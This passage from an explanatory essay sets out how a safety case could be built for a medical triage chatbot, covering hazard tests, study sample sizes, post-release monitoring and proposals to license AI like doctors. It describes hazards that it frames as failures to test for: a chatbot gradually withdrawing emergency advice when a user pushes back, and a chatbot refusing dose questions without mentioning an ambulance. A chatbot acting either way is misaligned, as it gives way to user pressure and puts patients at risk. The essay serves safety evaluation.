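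A safety case could also argue that the chatbot is no worse than a baseline, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of comparative argument among those in use.

The company's full list of hazards would be long, and different hazards would need different evidence, as three of them show.

### A missed heart attack

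A missed heart attack can kill, so the main task is to estimate and reduce the likelihood of missing one. The company could start with the design. Whenever a user mentions discomfort in the chest, jaw or arm, the software could make the chatbot ask about sweating, breathlessness and how long the discomfort has lasted before it suggests anything less urgent than calling an ambulance.

Simply instructing a model to ask more questions may not help. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. But it also cites a randomised study of 13,917 people in which chatbots that conducted a systematic symptom interview did better than ones that let the user lead.

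A rubric test can show whether the chatbot recognises a heart attack once it has the facts. Physicians could write 300 varied conversations and pass or fail each answer solely on the criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance now", so that points for plain language can't make up for failing it. The company would stop the release if the chatbot told even one of these patients to wait.

The test can't show how often real users provide the facts, or whether they go to hospital when the chatbot tells them to. The company needs a prospective study to find out.

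### How many people the study needs

In this study, adults with new symptoms use the chatbot, and the app records its advice and asks what they plan to do. A nurse immediately calls everyone the chatbot didn't send to emergency care, so nobody has to rely on it alone. Two weeks later, doctors use hospital and death records to decide who had an emergency, without knowing what the chatbot advised. A miss is an emergency for which the chatbot advised anything less than emergency care.

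| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest acceptable share of emergencies missed | 5% |
| Share the chatbot really misses | 2% |
| Highest acceptable chance of passing a chatbot that misses 5% | 5% |
| Lowest acceptable chance of passing a chatbot that misses 2% | 80% |
| Share of participants who have an emergency | 2% |
| Share of participants whom researchers can follow up | 80% |

If the chatbot misses a share *p* of emergencies, the binomial formula gives the chance of at most *c* misses in *n* emergencies:

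*Chance of passing* = sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. If the test has 300 emergencies and allows at most eight misses, a chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies has a 3.4% chance of passing, and one that misses 2% has an 85% chance. Both figures meet the requirements. Allowing nine misses would raise the 5% chatbot's chance of passing to 6.5%, which is too high, so nine or more misses would stop the release.

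If 2% of participants have an emergency, researchers have to follow up 15,000 people to find 300 emergencies. Because they lose a fifth of participants before follow-up is complete, they have to enrol 18,750. If only 1% had an emergency, they would have to enrol 37,500.

The calculation also assumes that each person takes part once, that the doctors judge every emergency correctly, that the chatbot doesn't change during the study, and that it misses emergencies as often among people researchers can't trace as among those they can. The last assumption is the weakest, because follow-up calls can't reach people who died at home. The study therefore uses death records as well.

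Such a study would be large but possible, since the symptom-interview study had about three-quarters as many participants. It would also be unusual. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review in which only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

The study also has to count over-triage. If the chatbot wrongly sent 10% of the 14,700 people without an emergency to hospital, it would cause 1,470 needless visits while catching about 294 emergencies, or five needless visits for each emergency caught.

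People may also ignore good advice. If the chatbot catches 98% of emergencies but only 80% of the people it warns plan to seek emergency care, about 22% of people with an emergency might still stay at home. The company would have to set a limit for this figure too, and stop the release if the result exceeded it.

Even this study would provide little evidence about heart attacks alone. If one emergency in ten were a heart attack, the study would include only 30 heart attacks. Even if the chatbot caught all of them, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%, by the rule of three. The company would need a further study that recruited only people with chest pain.

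### A wrong dose

The product isn't meant to advise on medicines, but users will ask about them. The man with chest pain wants to know what he can take, so the company has to treat questions about doses as foreseeable misuse.

Harmful advice can affect care even when a clinician reads it first. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a safety study from 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Inappropriate recommendations about medicines were the most common kind, at 46.2%. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting injury.

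The company could remove most of the hazard by having the software copy every dose from a table that pharmacists maintain, rather than letting the model write it. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, report that in one radiology system, looking up documents before answering cut invented advice about contrast agent doses from 8% to zero. They also warn that such systems depend on the quality of those documents.

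A rubric can check whether the chatbot names a suitable drug and tells people with kidney disease to ask a pharmacist first, but Farrow and colleagues found that it is poor at checking the dose. A computer can do this better by asking about every drug in the table in a hundred ways, including with misspelt names and mixed units, and comparing each dose in the replies with the table. A single dose above the table's maximum, or any dose that the model had written itself, would stop the release.

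Onitiu and colleagues warn that a precaution can create new hazards. If the man asks only how much aspirin to take, the chatbot might refuse to discuss doses and not mention an ambulance. The company therefore has to include emergencies in its dosing test.

### Reassurance over several turns

Suppose the chatbot does tell the man to call an ambulance. He answers that it's only the curry, then that his heart was fine at last year's check-up, then that he doesn't want to waste anyone's time. By his fifth message, the chatbot is suggesting that he rest and see how he feels. Each reply is only slightly less urgent than the one before, so a grader who read them one at a time might pass them all.

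The chatbot can also wrongly reassure a patient who leaves out an important symptom. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache but doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot recommends routine follow-up without asking how quickly the pain peaked. They also cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth of the full information, the rate at which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

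A rubric for single replies can check the first answer in such a conversation. To test the later answers, the company could run each of its 300 heart attack cases twice, once with a simulated patient who cooperates and once with one who withholds facts and objects. The medical facts would be the same, so a difference in the final advice would come from the patient's behaviour. The company would stop the release if the chatbot ever withdrew correct emergency advice without a new medical fact from the patient. The company could also keep the advice to call an ambulance on the screen until the user corrects the information that triggered it.

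The test results depend on how realistic the simulated patients are. Sivanathan and colleagues want developers to show that clinicians can't tell simulated conversations from real ones, that rare and dangerous illnesses appear as often and in as many forms as they do in life, and that results with the simulator predict results with real patients. The prospective study could help with the last requirement by recording how the same version of the chatbot handled real patients. If the chatbot gave way to real patients more often than to simulated ones, the company would have to improve the simulator and repeat the test before release.

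### Judging what remains

Suppose the chatbot passes every test and really does miss 2% of emergencies. If a million people use it in a year and 20,000 of them have an emergency, it will miss about 400.

That is within the company's 5% limit, but it may still be unacceptable. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a nurse who read every conversation about chest pain could prevent 50 of the 400 misses. The company would then have to hire the nurse or show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

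It should also compare the 400 with what would have happened without the chatbot. The study could ask participants what they plan to do, both before and after they use the chatbot. If 30% of those with an emergency planned to stay at home beforehand and only 10% still planned to afterwards, there would be a strong case for the chatbot despite its misses. If the share rose, even a perfect rubric score would not justify releasing it.

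A person or organisation, which safety engineers call the risk owner, has to accept the remaining risk. The decision and its reasons go into a hazard log, which the NHS standards also require.

### Monitoring and retesting

The evidence covers one version of the chatbot during one period. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that performance can drift even if nobody modifies the model.

The company could phone 1,000 randomly chosen users a month to learn what happened to them. If 2% had an emergency, that would be about 20 emergencies a month, so it would take 15 months to collect another 300. The company would also need faster signals, such as a sudden drop in the share of chest-pain conversations that end with advice to call an ambulance. Nurses could review conversations in which the chatbot told someone with a warning sign to stay at home, and hospitals could report patients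 who arrived late after using the chatbot. The company would investigate after one confirmed case of a missed heart attack, and suspend the chatbot's advice on chest pain after two with the same cause.

Another language model could read all the conversations, but it might miss what the chatbot missed. Clegg and colleagues built a demonstration in which one model assesses a patient's risks before an operation and others check its work. If a checker finds a critical risk that the first model missed, the system caps the score, regardless of the other points, and flags the case for human review. But all of the models might miss that the patient once took bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous years later, and the system would then not cap the score.

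Updates by the supplier are a separate problem. Stanford Medicine (2025) warns that a generative model can change daily. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could use contracts and technical controls to detect such changes. The triage company could sign a contract that fixes the model version and run a set of test conversations every night.

What it has to repeat depends on what changed:

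| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Underlying language model | All automated tests, physicians' review of a sample, and a period of use with nurse calls |
| Instructions or warning-sign questions | All automated tests and physicians' review of a sample |
| Dose table | The dosing test |
| Wording of the final advice | The emergency tests, and a study of whether users understand and follow the advice |

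Enrolling another 18,750 people for every new model would be impractical. The company could replay its 300 recorded emergencies, but a new model might ask questions that the patients had never answered. A smaller supervised release would reveal some of the differences between the models, but it would be too small to confirm the 5% limit again. The safety case would have to state that the evidence for that limit came from an older model.

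### Should chatbots be licensed like doctors?

A critic could object that this demands far more of a chatbot than anyone asks of a doctor. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the FDA's reasoning to medical school, which can't test students on every situation they will meet. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and then work alone, and on this view chatbots could qualify in the same way.

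Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licensing system for medical AI in *JAMA* in April 2026, which Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision, as a resident does. If it did well, it would receive a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting, and the licence would have to be renewed every year or two. A new federal office would run the licensing, and hospitals would still have to check the AI system's results on their own patients.

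Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard suggest a similar path of certification exams, supervised practice and regular recertification (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before approval. A national review board, with public and private members, might grant and withdraw certificates. Google develops medical AI, so it has a stake in such rules. Freyer and colleagues made a related proposal in 2025 for AI agents, which would gain autonomy in stages as they demonstrated competence.

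The comparison with doctors is fair in one respect, because doctors can have little supervision. In Healthy Debate's *Canada promised to watch its doctors train* (2026), a specialist recalls thousands of patient encounters during residency and says a supervising physician formally observed fewer than 10 of them. A chatbot that had completed the study of 15,000 people would have a much better documented record.

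But exams are better evidence about a doctor than about a chatbot, because the two make different kinds of error. A doctor who recognises a torn aorta will very probably recognise a severe asthma attack too. In the January 2026 test, ChatGPT Health always recognised a torn aorta but usually under-triaged severe asthma. Supporters of licensing can reply that doctors also have blind spots, which supervised practice is meant to find. This is a good reply if the supervised stage includes enough cases of each emergency, which a "set patient volume" made up mostly of coughs and back pain would not.

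Such a blind spot is more dangerous in a chatbot than in a doctor. A doctor who underestimates asthma endangers only their own patients, but a chatbot could repeat the mistake to millions of users before anyone noticed. Once the fault is detected, a correction can reach all of those users just as fast, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor overnight. Because this advantage depends on detection, a licence should limit the number of users at first and raise the limit as follow-up data come in.

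Silent updates are harder to reconcile with a licence that lasts a year because, unlike a doctor who has passed an exam, a chatbot may have its model replaced by the supplier overnight. The best solution is to license a specific version of the model in a specific product and require retesting after each change. Bergman similarly says that clinical risk arises where people use a system, and that reviewing the model alone is not enough.

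In the supervised stage, the trial should record the chatbot's advice before the supervisor intervenes, as the triage study does before the nurse calls. A trial that records only the final decision could overrate a bad chatbot whose supervisors caught its mistakes. It could also underrate a good one if supervisors made its decisions worse. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and three co-authors argue in an August 2026 essay that human correction is likely to worsen AI's performance where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone.

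A chatbot also can't lose its career over a mistake, as a clinician can. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain liable for their mistakes while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. One company may develop the model, another adapt it and a third supply add-ons. In an editorial, Rittenberg (2025) sees advantages in licensing but calls responsibility for errors a "thorny question".

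One answer is to hold an organisation liable. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would license the AI service as a new type of healthcare provider. Bergman's proposal would make the institution that uses the system responsible. That could work in a clinic, but no such institution is involved when someone uses a triage chatbot at home, so the law would have to hold the company itself responsible.

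A state's authority to license also doesn't guarantee supervision. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the state's pilot with Doctronic, according to Penn LDI (2026). The board said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch.

Rittenberg expects that any licensing system would still have to assess a model's specific potential for harm before release. Licensing the triage chatbot would therefore require nearly the same work as the safety case, since the hazard tests would serve as its exam and the study with nurse calls as its residency. Licensing could take less work than a safety case for the tool that explains potassium results, because a doctor already supervises it by reading each explanation.
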